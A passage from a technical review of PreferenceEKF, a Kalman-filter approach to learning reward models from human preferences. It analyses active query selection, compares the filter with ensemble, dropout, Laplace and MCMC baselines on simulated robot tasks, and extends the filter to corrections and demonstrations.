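$$I = h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} h(p_m)$$

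The second term is the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew the weights, so it measures the annotator's randomness. Zhou and Biyik write the same quantity as a single sum over the two possible answers and the sampled weights:

$$I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}\sum_{m=1}^{M} P(y\mid Q,\theta_m)\,\log_2\frac{M\,P(y\mid Q,\theta_m)}{\sum_{m'}P(y\mid Q,\theta_{m'})}$$

Both formulas estimate how much the label would reduce our uncertainty about the weights. Computing that reduction directly would take a trial update for each possible answer to each candidate, or 300,000 updates per question with PreferenceEKF's pool. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) avoids these updates by using the symmetry of mutual information. On average, knowing the weights would reduce our uncertainty about the label by the same amount,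 and we can compute that from the current posterior.

*Disagreement* uses only which option each sampled network prefers, coded as zero or one. Its score is the variance of these values, which peaks at 0.25 when the networks split evenly.

With just two samples, the three scores can already rank comparisons very differently:

| Predictions of the two samples | Predictive entropy (bits) | Disagreement | Information gain (bits) |
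|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.0003 |
| 0.99 and 0.6 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.21 |

If two posterior samples predict that option a will be preferred with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the answer will strongly favour one sample over the other. If both predict 0.5, either answer fits them equally well, so we learn nothing about which is right. Disagreement gives its highest score to predictions of 0.51 and 0.49, although we would learn almost nothing from the label, and it gives 0.99 and 0.6 a score of zero because both samples prefer option a.

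### The cost of scoring a large pool

An ensemble needs a separately trained network for each sample, so Zhou and Biyik used only five. With a Gaussian posterior, another sample takes little more than a multiplication by the projection matrix A, about a million operations for their standard network. More samples make the scores less noisy, which matters because noise may determine which of 150,000 candidates scores highest. When the predictions are close together, information gain is roughly proportional to their variance, and the typical error in an estimated variance is 71% with five samples and 14% with 100.

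In practice, the extra samples made no clear difference. When Zhou and Biyik varied M in the active filter, the final test log-likelihood was −0.220 with 5 samples and −0.223 with 150. Intermediate values of M gave slightly worse results, with no trend, and each result came from only three seeds.

Most of the computation in choosing a comparison goes into scoring the pool. Each prediction needs a reward for every step of two 50-step segments, so a straightforward implementation runs a network 1.5 billion times per question. On a machine with eight GPUs, the active filter took 12.1 minutes and the random one 9.9, so scoring added about two seconds per question. Scoring a fresh random subset of 1,000 candidates each time would take 150 times less computation, and the best of them would on average rank in the top 0.1% of the pool.

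The filter could also do without samples. Its belief about Δ for one comparison has mean m and variance s² = g^⊤Σg, and Houlsby and colleagues derive an approximate information gain from two such numbers. They assume Gaussian noise in the annotator's judgement, and rescaling Δ adapts their formula to the logistic curve:

$$I \approx h(P) - \frac{C}{\sqrt{ks^2 + C^2}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{k m^2}{2(ks^2 + C^2)}\right), \qquad k = \frac{\pi}{8},\quad C^2 = \frac{\pi \ln 2}{2}$$

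P is the probability averaged over the belief, as in the one-step-ahead checks. For the first label in the one-weight example (m = 0, s = 1), the formula gives 0.14 bits, which agrees with numerical integration. The formula needs one gradient per candidate, which takes about a twentieth of the arithmetic of using 100 samples. Its accuracy depends on how closely the network's tangent matches the network over the spread of the posterior, and Zhou and Biyik don't test the approximation.

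When several annotators are working at once, the learner can pick one question, shrink Σ as if someone had answered it, and then pick the next. This works because the covariance update doesn't depend on the answer, and it avoids sending out nearly identical comparisons.

### What active choice bought

Zhou and Biyik tested five methods on 12 simulated control tasks, with 12 seeds each. Each method had an active version, which chose comparisons by information gain, and a random version. For each run, Zhou and Biyik computed the normalised area under the curve of test log-likelihood against the number of labels, which is higher when the model learns quickly and when the final model is good. They then tested whether the active version scored higher than the random one.

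| Method | Active minus random | p-value | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 | 0.59 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 | 4.93 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | −0.36 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.90 |
| Last-layer sampling (MCMC) | 0.03 | < 0.001 | 1.92 |

The filter gained a twelfth of what the ensemble gained. Its gain wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out a small benefit. The effect size and p-value match an unpaired comparison of 12 active runs with 12 random ones. If that was the test, the true gain is probably below about 0.03. The active and random runs shared seeds, so comparing them in pairs by seed could detect a smaller effect.

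The other two acquisition functions, disagreement and predictive entropy, did worse. Neither the active filter nor last-layer sampling beat its random version with either one. The filter did especially badly with disagreement on one pen-twirling task and one maze task, which lowered its average.

Active choice didn't help any of the five methods when the labels came from a crowd of human annotators. Zhou and Biyik attribute the poor results there to differences between the annotators' preferences. They describe the active filter's overall advantage on three tasks with camera images as promising, but it varied between tasks, and they report no significance test.

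Some of the paper's wording is more favourable than these results justify. According to the title, subspace inference enables "efficient active reward learning", and according to one appendix, every method performed better with queries chosen by information gain than with random ones. The table contradicts that for dropout, and for the filter the difference could be chance. The conclusion in the statistical appendix is more cautious: the active filter performs on par with the random one. The filter learned efficiently, but these experiments provide little evidence that actively choosing the comparisons was the reason.

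### Why the filter gained so little

A method that does well with random questions has less to gain from better ones. PreferenceEKF often predicts well before its first question, which raises the curves of both its random and active versions. The paper also compares the active filter with the other active methods, and combining those differences with the table puts the random ensemble about 0.16 below the random filter. Active choice closed most of that gap. The random Laplace and dropout models were even further behind, by about 0.24 and 0.22, but active choice helped them little or not at all. To benefit from active choice, a method therefore also needs uncertainty estimates good enough to find the useful questions.

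The label budget may have been too small. Early on, a random question can be nearly as informative as the best one. If the belief about Δ is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5, a label provides about 0.65 bits, and no label can provide more than 1. Random questions become wasteful later, when most of them repeat what the filter has already learned. With 200 coordinates, 60 labels may not be enough to reach that stage.

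The constant noise level could also have hurt the active version. Information gain favours comparisons with an average prediction near 50%, where V = 0.07 makes the filter treat one label as about 3.6 labels. In the one-weight example, the first label provides 0.14 bits about the weight, but the filter shrinks its variance as if it had received 0.46 bits. Active choice would then make the filter overconfident faster than random choice does. Repeating the experiment with Bernoulli noise would test this.

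Reducing uncertainty about the weights isn't quite the same goal as predicting preferences. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) study linear rewards and aim to predict the winner of every comparison in a pool. In one of their examples, each of d comparisons depends on its own weight, and all have clear winners except one, which has a small margin ε. A rule that always picks the comparison with the widest uncertainty needs on the order of d/ε² labels, because it keeps selecting comparisons whose winner is already clear. A rule that moves on once the winner is clear needs about d + 1/ε². For d = 200 and ε = 0.1, that is 20,000 labels against 300, ignoring constants and logarithms.

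Zhao and Jun's greedy rule selects the comparison with the largest value of cs − |m|, where c sets the confidence level. A filter already has both m and s. Information gain also takes the mean into account, but it can lead to a different choice. Suppose one comparison has m = 4 and s = 1.5, and another has m = 0.1 and s = 0.4. Information gain is higher for the first, at about 0.05 bits against 0.03, although its winner is already more than 99% certain. With c = 2, the greedy rule selects the second, whose winner is only about 60% certain. Zhao and Jun report that their methods beat existing ones on real and synthetic preference data. Their goal of identifying the winner suits a model that only has to rank responses. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of reward differences, so estimating a difference more precisely can still be useful when the winner is clear.

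### Evidence from other preference learners

Active choice has produced larger gains elsewhere, usually with more labels. In a simulated human–robot system, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) estimates how many questions each strategy needs to reduce preference error to 10%. Random choice needed 958, mutual information (another name for information gain) needed 563, and a rule that targets comparisons near unresolved preference boundaries needed 413. All three are several times PreferenceEKF's label count, which fits the explanation that 60 labels were too few. In a small interactive setting, *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) also reports much slower convergence when random questions replace its active rule.

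Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) report the closest test on a language model in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*. They put a Gaussian posterior on the last layer of a small reward model, about 512 weights, and used another reward model as the annotator. Their rule for choosing comparisons mixes two aims, refining comparisons among strong responses and finding rivals whose chance of beating the current best is uncertain. With 1,400 labels and three runs, the best mixture reached 59.7% accuracy, against 56.1% for random pairs. With 3,500 labels the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, but from a single run. The random baseline did worse with more than twice the labels, so noise or a difference in the test sets probably explains part of the gap.

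*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) makes a much larger claim. Its system trains a language model with nine billion parameters and uses an ensemble of small reward networks to choose which two responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched conventional offline training on 200,000. A large reward model simulated the labels. The system also updates both models continually and adds a small bonus to every training signal, and these changes contribute to the tenfold reduction in labels.

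In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues found almost no benefit from active selection. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on the labels without a separate reward model, and tested models with up to seven billion parameters. Active selection didn't consistently improve win rates and took about 20 times as long per cycle. They suggest that pretrained models need little steering and that random pairs of the models' responses are already varied enough. The one clear benefit was stability on a harmlessness task, where some runs of the weakest model collapsed with random pairs, while active selection kept the model's general abilities almost unchanged.

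This result is weaker evidence about filters than it first appears. The active rule in Oh and colleagues picks prompts where the language model's output is uncertain, then picks the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. A large difference usually means the reward model is confident about which response is better, so the rule often picks pairs that a rule based on information gain would skip.

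### When the posterior is wrong

Using the posterior to choose comparisons introduces no bias if the model is right and inference is exact. If the posterior is approximate, its errors affect which data the learner collects. Suppose the posterior wrongly implies that option a almost always loses in some kind of comparison, with m = −4.6 and s = 1. The information gain is then about 0.01 bits, compared with 0.14 bits for m = 0 and the same s. The active learner will therefore almost never choose the comparisons that would reveal the error, whereas a random learner will choose them as often as they occur in the pool.

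The opposite problem arises where the model has little data. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* suggests that choosing comparisons by mutual information can favour regions where plausible models extrapolate differently, even if labels there do little to improve predictions on ordinary comparisons. A neural reward model probably has the same weakness, since unusual behaviour can produce a long gradient g and so a large s². The learner might use many of its few comparisons on strange robot postures that the finished policy will never adopt.

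More labels can't fix a model that can't represent the annotator's preferences. In the same simulation, a linear reward model levelled off above the 10% error threshold even with the best questions, while a more flexible one kept improving. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) likewise warns that a mismatch between a person's preferences and the assumed class of models can make elicitation less effective. A subspace filter has such a limit built in. Its samples all give the same prediction wherever the subspace can't change it, and an acquisition function treats that agreement as certainty.

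Choosing some of the questions at random, perhaps one in five, is a simple protection because the answers can expose confident mistakes. Scoring only a random subset of the pool gives some protection against strange outliers, since most of them won't be in it. But with a budget of 60 labels and a filter like PreferenceEKF, choosing every question at random is a reasonable default. In the paper's results, random questions lose about 0.01 in normalised area, and they remove the need to score a pool.

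## Checking the filter against retraining and sampling methods

Refitting on all the labels can correct early mistakes that a filter can't, so it is the natural standard for judging how much accuracy the filter loses. Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with four methods that refit. On simulated tasks, the filter predicted preferences about as well as the best of the four and better than the other three, and it was faster than all of them. Part of that lead comes from how Zhou and Biyik set up the comparison.

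### How the rivals represent uncertainty

All four competing methods retrain a network by gradient descent after each new label. They differ in how they then produce a set of plausible reward models.

A *deep ensemble* trains several copies of the network from different random starting weights and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used this disagreement to choose questions, but describes the method as "a crude approximation" and reports that it hurt performance on some tasks. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that different random seeds alone made the copies diverse enough. Zhou and Biyik trained five copies, each with its own starting weights and data shuffling.

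*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for language-model reward models, describes a problem with measuring uncertainty by the spread of an ensemble's rewards. Adding a constant to every reward changes no preference, so the copies can differ by constants and seem to disagree even when they predict the same preferences. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that pulls rewards towards zero. Measuring the spread of Δ instead of the spread of the rewards also avoids the problem.

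*Dropout* trains a single network and switches off random parts of it, both during training and when making predictions. Each random pattern acts as a different reward model. Zhou and Biyik dropped weights with probability 0.3 and used 100 patterns. The dropout rate stays the same as more labels arrive, so the spread across these models need not shrink.

The *Laplace approximation* fits the weights and then places a Gaussian around them. In its usual form, the precision for n labels is

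$$\Sigma^{-1} = \lambda I + \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j(1-p_j)\,g_j g_j^\top$$

where λ is the prior precision, which Zhou and Biyik set to 1,000. This is the same sum that a filter with Bernoulli noise accumulates, except that Laplace recomputes every p and g at the latest weights, while the filter leaves each term as it was when the label arrived. The Bayesian method in *RewardUQ* applies Laplace to a linear last layer and drops the factor p(1 − p) to avoid the recomputation. That makes a label on an obvious winner count as much as a label on a close call. A filter avoids the recomputation without that side effect.

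*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) takes a random walk through the space of weights and, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It doesn't assume that the posterior is Gaussian, but it is very slow for thousands of weights. A common compromise is to train the hidden layers by gradient descent and sample only the last layer. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* used a similar division to learn Atari games from ranked demonstrations, with features pretrained on other tasks. Zhou and Biyik ran 20 warm-up steps and 500 sampling steps after each label, then kept 100 of the samples.

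### Accuracy on twelve simulated tasks

The main comparison uses the same runs in which Zhou and Biyik tested active against random choice. These runs cover 12 tasks, with 12 seeds and a budget of 60 labels. The tasks come from D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour for reinforcement learning, and include simulated running and walking, a robot hand that twirls a pen, and navigation in mazes. A program that knew each task's true reward supplied the labels, and roughly 5 to 15% of them were wrong.

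The table gives the active filter's lead over the active version of each rival, in normalised area under the curve of test log-likelihood:

| Rival | Filter's lead | p-value | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.05 | < 0.001 | 2.26 |
| Dropout | 0.25 | < 0.001 | 5.23 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.21 | < 0.001 | 5.17 |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.01 | 0.064 | 0.57 |

If the normalised area is an average over the labels, the filter typically assigned the observed answer about 28% more probability than dropout and 5% more than the ensemble. The difference between the filter and last-layer MCMC was not statistically significant.

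The effect sizes look enormous because Cohen's d divides the filter's lead by the variation between runs, which is small after averaging over 12 tasks. New seeds on the same tasks would therefore almost certainly give the same ordering. The effect sizes are much weaker evidence that the filter would lead on a new task, although it matched or beat the other methods on nearly all of the 12 individually.

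Zhou and Biyik describe the area as measuring the rate of improvement, but it also depends on where the curve starts. A curve that climbs steadily from −0.7 to −0.3 averages −0.5, which is 0.2 lower than a curve that stays at −0.3. That gap is nearly as large as the filter's lead over Laplace, even though the flat curve did not improve with more labels and both curves end at the same value. PreferenceEKF did start ahead on many tasks, but that can't fully explain its lead, since it also finished with the best or joint best log-likelihood on most tasks.

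### Ensemble size, scale and tuning

The ensemble had only five members. When Zhou and Biyik varied the number of samples in the filter, with three seeds, they did the same for the ensemble and dropout. The table gives the final test log-likelihoods:

| Networks | PreferenceEKF | Deep ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.220 | −0.518 | −0.774 |
| 15 | −0.292 | −0.538 | −0.612 |
| 30 | −0.267 | −0.462 | −0.704 |
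| 50 | −0.249 | −0.508 | −0.823 |
| 75 | −0.279 | −0.477 | −0.680 |
| 100 | −0.255 | −0.308 | −0.721 |
| 150 | −0.223 | −0.368 | −0.629 |

The ensemble improved a lot at the two largest sizes. With 100 networks it was 0.05 behind the filter, a gap too small to distinguish reliably from zero with three seeds. With 150 it was 0.15 behind, but the filter's standard deviation in that row is 0.000, which three separate runs are unlikely to produce, so the row may come from a single run. A five-member ensemble therefore understates how well ensembles can perform, though few people would train 100 networks.

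In the opposite control, Zhou and Biyik limited every method to five networks on all 12 tasks, with five seeds. The filter still had the best log-likelihood, so its lead doesn't depend on having more samples.

Even the true reward function couldn't score zero on these tests, because the simulated annotator answers at random when two options are close in reward. If the reward gaps roughly follow a bell curve, the true function would score about −0.23 with 10% mistaken labels and −0.12 with 5%. The filter may therefore have had little room to improve on some tasks, which would also make it hard to distinguish its results from those of last-layer MCMC.

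Dropout scored below −0.69, the score for guessing 50% every time, in four of the seven rows. It may still have ranked the options well, because overconfidence also lowers the score. Suppose the true Δ is 1 for every pair, so the better option wins 73% of the time. A model with exactly the right rewards scores −0.58. A model whose rewards are all three times too large ranks every pair correctly but gives the better option a 95% chance of winning, and it scores −0.86. The gap of 0.27 is about as large as the filter's lead over dropout in the main comparison. Multiplying every Δ by one constant, fitted on a few spare labels, would correct such a model. Reporting the scores after this correction, or the plain ranking accuracy, would show how much of the filter's lead comes from the scale of the rewards.

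Uneven tuning may also have favored the filter. Zhou and Biyik tuned the filter's three noise levels but describe no comparable search for the ensemble's learning rate, the dropout probability or the Laplace prior. The dropout probability of 0.3 is high for layers of 64 units. Tuning these settings carefully would probably narrow the gaps, though by an unknown amount.

PreferenceEKF also differs from each rival in its subspace, prior and update method, so its lead can't be credited to filtering in particular. The comparison omits an obvious baseline, which would keep the same subspace and prior but refit the 200 coordinates to all the labels each time. Any difference between that method and the filter would show what the filter loses by passing over the data only once.

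### Runtime and equal compute

An active run took 12.1 minutes with the filter, roughly five times as long with the ensemble, 354.6 minutes (29 times as long) with Laplace and 780.2 minutes (64 times as long) with last-layer MCMC. Only the filter is close to fast enough for a person answering questions live. With 60 questions, an annotator would wait about 12 seconds between questions for the filter, a minute for the ensemble, six minutes for Laplace and 13 for MCMC.

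The filter's own updates account for at most a few seconds of those 12 minutes, even with five re-linearisations per label, because updating 200 coordinates takes only a few million multiplications. Compilation and repeatedly scoring the test comparisons probably take up most of the rest, so the measured ratios don't isolate the time it takes to learn from a label.

The two slowest rivals could also be much faster. MCMC keeps the hidden layers fixed while it samples the last layer. The reward of a segment is then the last layer's weights times the sum of 64 features over the segment, and the code can compute that sum once and store it. Checking one setting of the weights against all 68 labels takes about 4,400 multiplications, so 520 steps should finish in seconds. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* uses the same shortcut to draw 100,000 samples.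 Laplace has a similar one. Its precision matrix is a multiple of the identity plus one term per label, so the code can sample without building all 29 million entries. Retraining the hidden layers would still take time, but the 64-fold gap to the filter's closest rival in accuracy probably comes more from the implementation than from the method.

Sharing one network also reduces the computation needed to train an ensemble. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) freezes a pretrained language model and trains only a set of small reward heads on its output. A robot reward model with a good pretrained feature network could do the same.

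The filter's runtime advantage over the ensemble and dropout grows with the number of networks and their size. Zhou and Biyik tested up to 150 networks in one experiment and up to about two million weights in another. In both, the filter had the lowest runtime, its runtime grew the most slowly, and it remained the most accurate. They ran these tests on CPUs and trained the ensemble's members one after another, because training them in parallel ran out of GPU memory. A smaller ensemble that fits in memory would perform better against the filter than it does in their results.

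Another test cut the other methods' gradient steps to match the filter's compute per label, and used five networks for every method. The ensemble, dropout and Laplace all failed to fit the preferences. The filter and last-layer MCMC still fit them, and the filter remained the fastest. This is good evidence that a filter gets more out of a very small amount of computation. It doesn't show that the filter is more accurate when there is time to train the other methods properly, as there usually is with 60 labels and a small network.

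### Calibration on one task

A model is calibrated if the answers to which it assigns 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between each bin's mean prediction and observed frequency, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. The *Brier score* is the average of (y − p)², where p is the predicted probability and y is the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better for both.

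Zhou and Biyik report ECE and Brier scores for one walking task with three seeds. The filter had the lowest ECE and the second-lowest Brier score, behind the active ensemble. In their reliability diagrams, which pool all the tasks, the filter and last-layer MCMC were closest to perfect calibration. These results are fairly weak support for the abstract's claim that PreferenceEKF is better calibrated than competing methods.

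There is also a question about how they computed the ECE. Their code always stores the preferred option second. This does no harm in training, because swapping the options in a Bradley–Terry model only flips the sign of Δ, but it can invalidate a calibration test. If the bins use the predicted probability of the second option, the observed frequency is 100% in every bin, and the ECE becomes one minus the average prediction. A perfectly calibrated model that is always 90% confident then scores 0.18, while an overconfident model that is always 99% confident but right only 90% of the time scores 0.11, which looks better.

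Binning by the model's confidence in its own predicted winner avoids this. Zhou and Biyik say their diagrams cover only half of the probability range, which suggests that they binned this way, but their description leaves this unclear. *RewardUQ* clearly avoids the problem, because it adds a flipped copy of each test comparison with the opposite label. With these copies, the calibrated model in the example scores 0 and the overconfident one scores 0.09. The order of the options doesn't affect the Brier score, and the ensemble had the best Brier score.

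### Policies trained on the learned rewards

Zhou and Biyik labelled the recorded behaviour in all 12 datasets with each method's learned rewards, averaged over the sampled networks. They then trained policies on the labelled data using implicit Q-learning, which learns only from recordings. They trained each policy for a million steps, with five seeds.

All the methods led to policies of similar quality, as good as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. The large differences in log-likelihood made no visible difference to behaviour. Zhou and Biyik note that other researchers have seen the same weak link between a reward model's test score and the quality of the policy it produces.

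This is probably partly because they normalised the rewards before training the policies. Normalising removes any error in overall scale, so the model in the earlier example with rewards three times too large would produce the same policy as the accurate one. The choice of data matters too, because an algorithm of this kind trained on recordings of experts mostly imitates them, whatever the rewards are. To check for this, they also trained policies with every reward set to zero, following *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. On most tasks, these policies scored lowest and policies trained on the true reward scored highest. Where the two scores are close, the task is a poor test of a reward model.

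These results show that the filter's rewards are good enough to train on, but they provide no evidence that it leads to a better final policy than an ensemble does. They also don't cover the harder case, in which a policy explores freely and can find behaviour that the reward model overrates.

### Robots, images and human annotators

For real robot data, Zhou and Biyik used SOAR, a collection of recordings from five robot arms doing jobs such as putting a blue block into a wooden bowl. Each recording is marked as a success or a failure. Zhou and Biyik paired each success with a failure and labelled the success as preferred. Only three tasks had enough successes and failures. Over 12 seeds per task, the filter and last-layer MCMC did best.

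The recordings are real, but the preferences are again artificial and simpler than a person's would be. The model never has to compare two successes. Its only inputs are the arm's position, its rotation and whether the gripper is open, which don't show whether the block landed in the bowl. The model has to infer this from the arm's movement, and what it learns might not carry over to a bowl in another place.

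On the three camera-image tasks, the filter performed as well as the ensemble, and dropout did worse than both. Zhou and Biyik left out Laplace and last-layer MCMC because of the computation they require, so the image results don't include the one method that matched the filter elsewhere.

Human labels gave the least encouraging result. With crowd-sourced preferences and five seeds per task, no method predicted the held-out labels well.

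Disagreement among the annotators probably does lower the scores, but Zhou and Biyik's explanation, that it gives the posterior several peaks, seems wrong. Suppose half of the annotators prefer speed and half prefer smoothness. When they compare a fast, jerky movement with a slow, smooth one, their labels split evenly, and the single reward function that fits best gives p = 0.5. The posterior then has one peak, at a reward function that favors neither movement. With a linear reward and a Gaussian prior, the posterior has a single peak whatever the labels are. A more flexible posterior over one shared reward therefore wouldn't help much. The model would need a separate reward for each annotator or group of annotators.

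The low scores might also reflect noise in the annotators' choices, or details that annotators saw in the videos but the state variables don't record. If every comparison split the annotators 75 to 25, a perfect model of the crowd would score only −0.56. Asking several people about the same comparisons would show how close the methods came to the best possible score. Without that, it's unclear whether the filter is bad or the annotators are unpredictable, and the evidence that PreferenceEKF works is limited to simulated annotators.

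### A checklist for a new run

Anyone who trains a reward model with a filter can repeat the useful parts of this comparison on a small scale if they keep the labels, which the filter itself doesn't need.

1. **Held-out log-likelihood.** Set aside some randomly chosen comparisons. Compare the score with −0.69 and with the score before the first label, so that a head start doesn't pass for learning. In the earlier example, the standard error was about 0.07 with 60 labels, and with 200 it falls to about 0.04. That is enough to reveal a gap like the one between the filter and Laplace, but not the 0.01 between the filter and last-layer MCMC.
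2. **Calibration error.** Include the flipped copy of each comparison. Small test sets inflate the ECE. With 200 comparisons spread evenly over five levels of confidence, a perfectly calibrated model would still score about 0.05, which is the upper limit that *RewardUQ* allows when it selects models. A model that always answers 50% scores a perfect zero, so this number means nothing on its own.
3. **Brier score.** Always answering 50% scores 0.25 here, so the score exposes a model that is calibrated but useless. It is also gentler than the log-likelihood on single mistakes. A wrong answer at 99% confidence costs 0.98 against a maximum of 1, while its log-likelihood of −4.6 can dominate a small test set. If the two scores rank two models differently, a few confident errors are the likely cause.
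4. **A refit on all the data.** Fit the same coordinates, with the same prior, to every label at once, and compare both the mean and the covariance with the filter's. Take the three labels about speed and grip force. A refit with a Laplace covariance gives a mean of (−0.11, −0.64) and variances of 0.64 and 0.76. The filter with Bernoulli noise reached the same mean, with variances of 0.63 and 0.74, so a single pass lost almost nothing. With V = 0.07 the filter ends at (0.18, −1.44) with variances of 0.41 and 0.57. It has the wrong sign for speed, more than twice the right effect for grip force, and too much confidence in both. For 200 coordinates and 60 labels, a refit takes little enough time to run every ten labels or so. MCMC on the same coordinates would also test the Gaussian shape.
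5. **Shifted data.** A trained policy will produce behaviour that the pool of comparisons didn't contain, so test on some that differs from the training data, such as expert walking after training on clumsy walking. Accuracy will usually fall, and the model's confidence should fall with it. *RewardUQ*, which trains on one dataset and tests on another, counts the comparisons where a model is wrong although its uncertainty ranges for the two rewards don't overlap. In its experiments the best method changed with the training data and the pretrained network. A subspace filter needs this test more than most, because its uncertainty can't grow in directions that it doesn't track.

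## Adapting the filter to corrections and demonstrations

People can also teach a robot by pushing its arm onto a better path (a correction) or by performing the task themselves (a demonstration). Neither gives a yes-or-no label, so the filter needs a different model of how the data depend on the reward. A Kalman filter needs few changes to learn a small linear reward from corrections. The closest existing method for training a neural network reward on demonstrations keeps the form of the filter but loses its measure of uncertainty.

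### Corrections as readings of feature counts

Losey and O'Malley consider a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. The robot plans a path ξ, and the user pushes it onto a different path ξ_h, perhaps to keep the cup away from a laptop. Each path has a short vector of feature counts φ(ξ), whose entries measure things like how much of the path crosses the laptop and how much crosses the table. The reward is θ·φ(ξ), where θ contains one weight per feature.

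A standard rule for this problem, the Preference Perceptron, raises the weights of features that the correction increased and lowers the weights of those it decreased:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,[\phi(\xi_h) - \phi(\xi)]$$

The learning rate α is the same for every feature, however much earlier corrections have shown about each one.

Losey and O'Malley turn this into a filter by treating θ as the hidden state and φ(ξ_h) as the reading. They assume that the user has in mind the best possible path under θ and misses it by Gaussian noise, because guiding an arm exactly is hard. The predicted reading is then the feature counts of the path that the robot has just planned, so the EKF update is

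$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + K\,[\phi(\xi_h) - \phi(\xi)]$$

The Kalman gain K replaces α and has one row and one column per feature. If the filter's uncertainty about the laptop weight is already low, a correction that changes both counts will mostly update the table weight.

Doubling every weight leaves the best path unchanged, so the scale of θ can't be learned from corrections unless the planner also has a penalty with a fixed weight, such as one on path length. In one of the two simulated comparisons, the robot starts with all weights at zero, where the linear reward ranks all paths equally, so the planner presumably has such a penalty.

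### The unscented filter

An EKF needs to know how the best path's feature counts change as the weights change, which means differentiating through a planner. The best path can also jump, for instance from one side of a laptop to the other. Losey and O'Malley present the EKF because its equations are easier to interpret, but they ran their simulations with an *unscented* Kalman filter, which can do better on nonlinear problems. With k weights, it works as follows:

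1. Pick 2k + 1 settings of the weights, called sigma points. One is the mean, and the others lie in pairs on either side of it, along the columns of a matrix square root of Σ.
2. Run the planner at each sigma point and record the feature counts.
3. Compute the weighted average of the counts, their covariance, and the covariance C between weights and counts. Adding the measurement noise V to the covariance of the counts gives S.
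4. Set K = CS⁻¹, move the mean by K times the prediction error, and subtract KSK^⊤ from Σ.

Suppose the robot has one weight, for crossing a table. It crosses (count 1) if the weight is positive and goes around (count 0) otherwise. The belief has mean 0.2 and variance 1, and the user pushes the robot around the table. A tiny change in the weight at 0.2 doesn't change the path, so the slope is zero and the EKF doesn't update the belief. An unscented filter that gives the central point zero weight evaluates 1.2 and −0.8, gets counts of 1 and 0, and predicts 0.5. With V = 0.25, the gain is 1. The mean moves to −0.3, the variance falls to 0.5, and the robot goes around the table next time.

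Each sigma point requires a run of the planner, so even two weights need five runs. Zhao and Molloy (2024), in *Extended Kalman Filtering for Recursive Online Discrete-Time Inverse Optimal Control*, show that using derivatives instead can take much less computation when the problem is smooth. Their EKF infers two to five parameters of an expert's cost function from noisy measurements of the expert's motion. It computes the derivatives by solving a second, simpler control problem, for a total of two problems per step, while an unscented filter solves up to 11. On five simulated tasks, including a pendulum and a quadrotor, the two filters were similarly accurate and the EKF was significantly faster.

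Zhao and Molloy also prove that the EKF's mean squared error stays bounded if the first estimate is close enough to the truth, the derivatives and covariance stay within limits, and the process noise stays above zero. They acknowledge that this noise has no statistical justification in their problem, because the parameters never change. The method also assumes known dynamics and an expert who acts optimally. In the simulations, the measurement noise had a variance of at most 0.00001, which makes the measurements much more precise than human corrections.

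### Choosing the scene before the correction

The filter's next covariance doesn't depend on what the user does, so the robot can calculate in advance how much it would learn from a correction in each scene. Losey and O'Malley's active learner picks the scene that minimises the Frobenius norm of that covariance, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The robot can vary its starting position or, in a virtual scene, move the laptop and the table.

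This rule favours scenes where a small change in the weights would change the feature counts a lot. A scene with the laptop far from the planned path is useless, because no small correction would change the laptop's count. If the table weight is more uncertain than the laptop weight, the robot starts closer to the table. One drawback is that, unlike information gain, the norm depends on the units of the features, so rescaling a feature can change which scene is chosen.

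Once the corrections stop, the robot can use the covariance to act cautiously. Ideally, it would find each path's lowest reward across the mean and 2k nearby weight settings, then choose the path for which that reward is highest. Losey and O'Malley simplify this by finding the best path for each setting and following the one with the lowest reward. This is easier to compute, but the chosen path can differ from the ideal one and may do badly under another setting. In their examples, the cautious robot avoided the table when it was unsure whether the user wanted it to cross.

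### Simulations with a biased teacher

The simulations use two features and 48 possible scenes to compare the perceptron, the filter with random scenes and the filter with chosen scenes. The perceptron and the random-scene filter each ran 100 times, while the chosen-scene filter is deterministic and ran once. Losey and O'Malley set the perceptron's learning rate at each step to the average diagonal entry of the filter's gain, so the filter's advantage doesn't come simply from larger steps.

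The filter assumes that the user shows a noisy version of the ideal path, but the simulated user moves only the waypoint furthest from its ideal position, and only towards that position. Both filters still learned faster than the perceptron, as measured by the error in the weights and by the reward lost over all 48 scenes. Choosing scenes helped most when the robot started with a good estimate of one weight and a poor estimate of the other.

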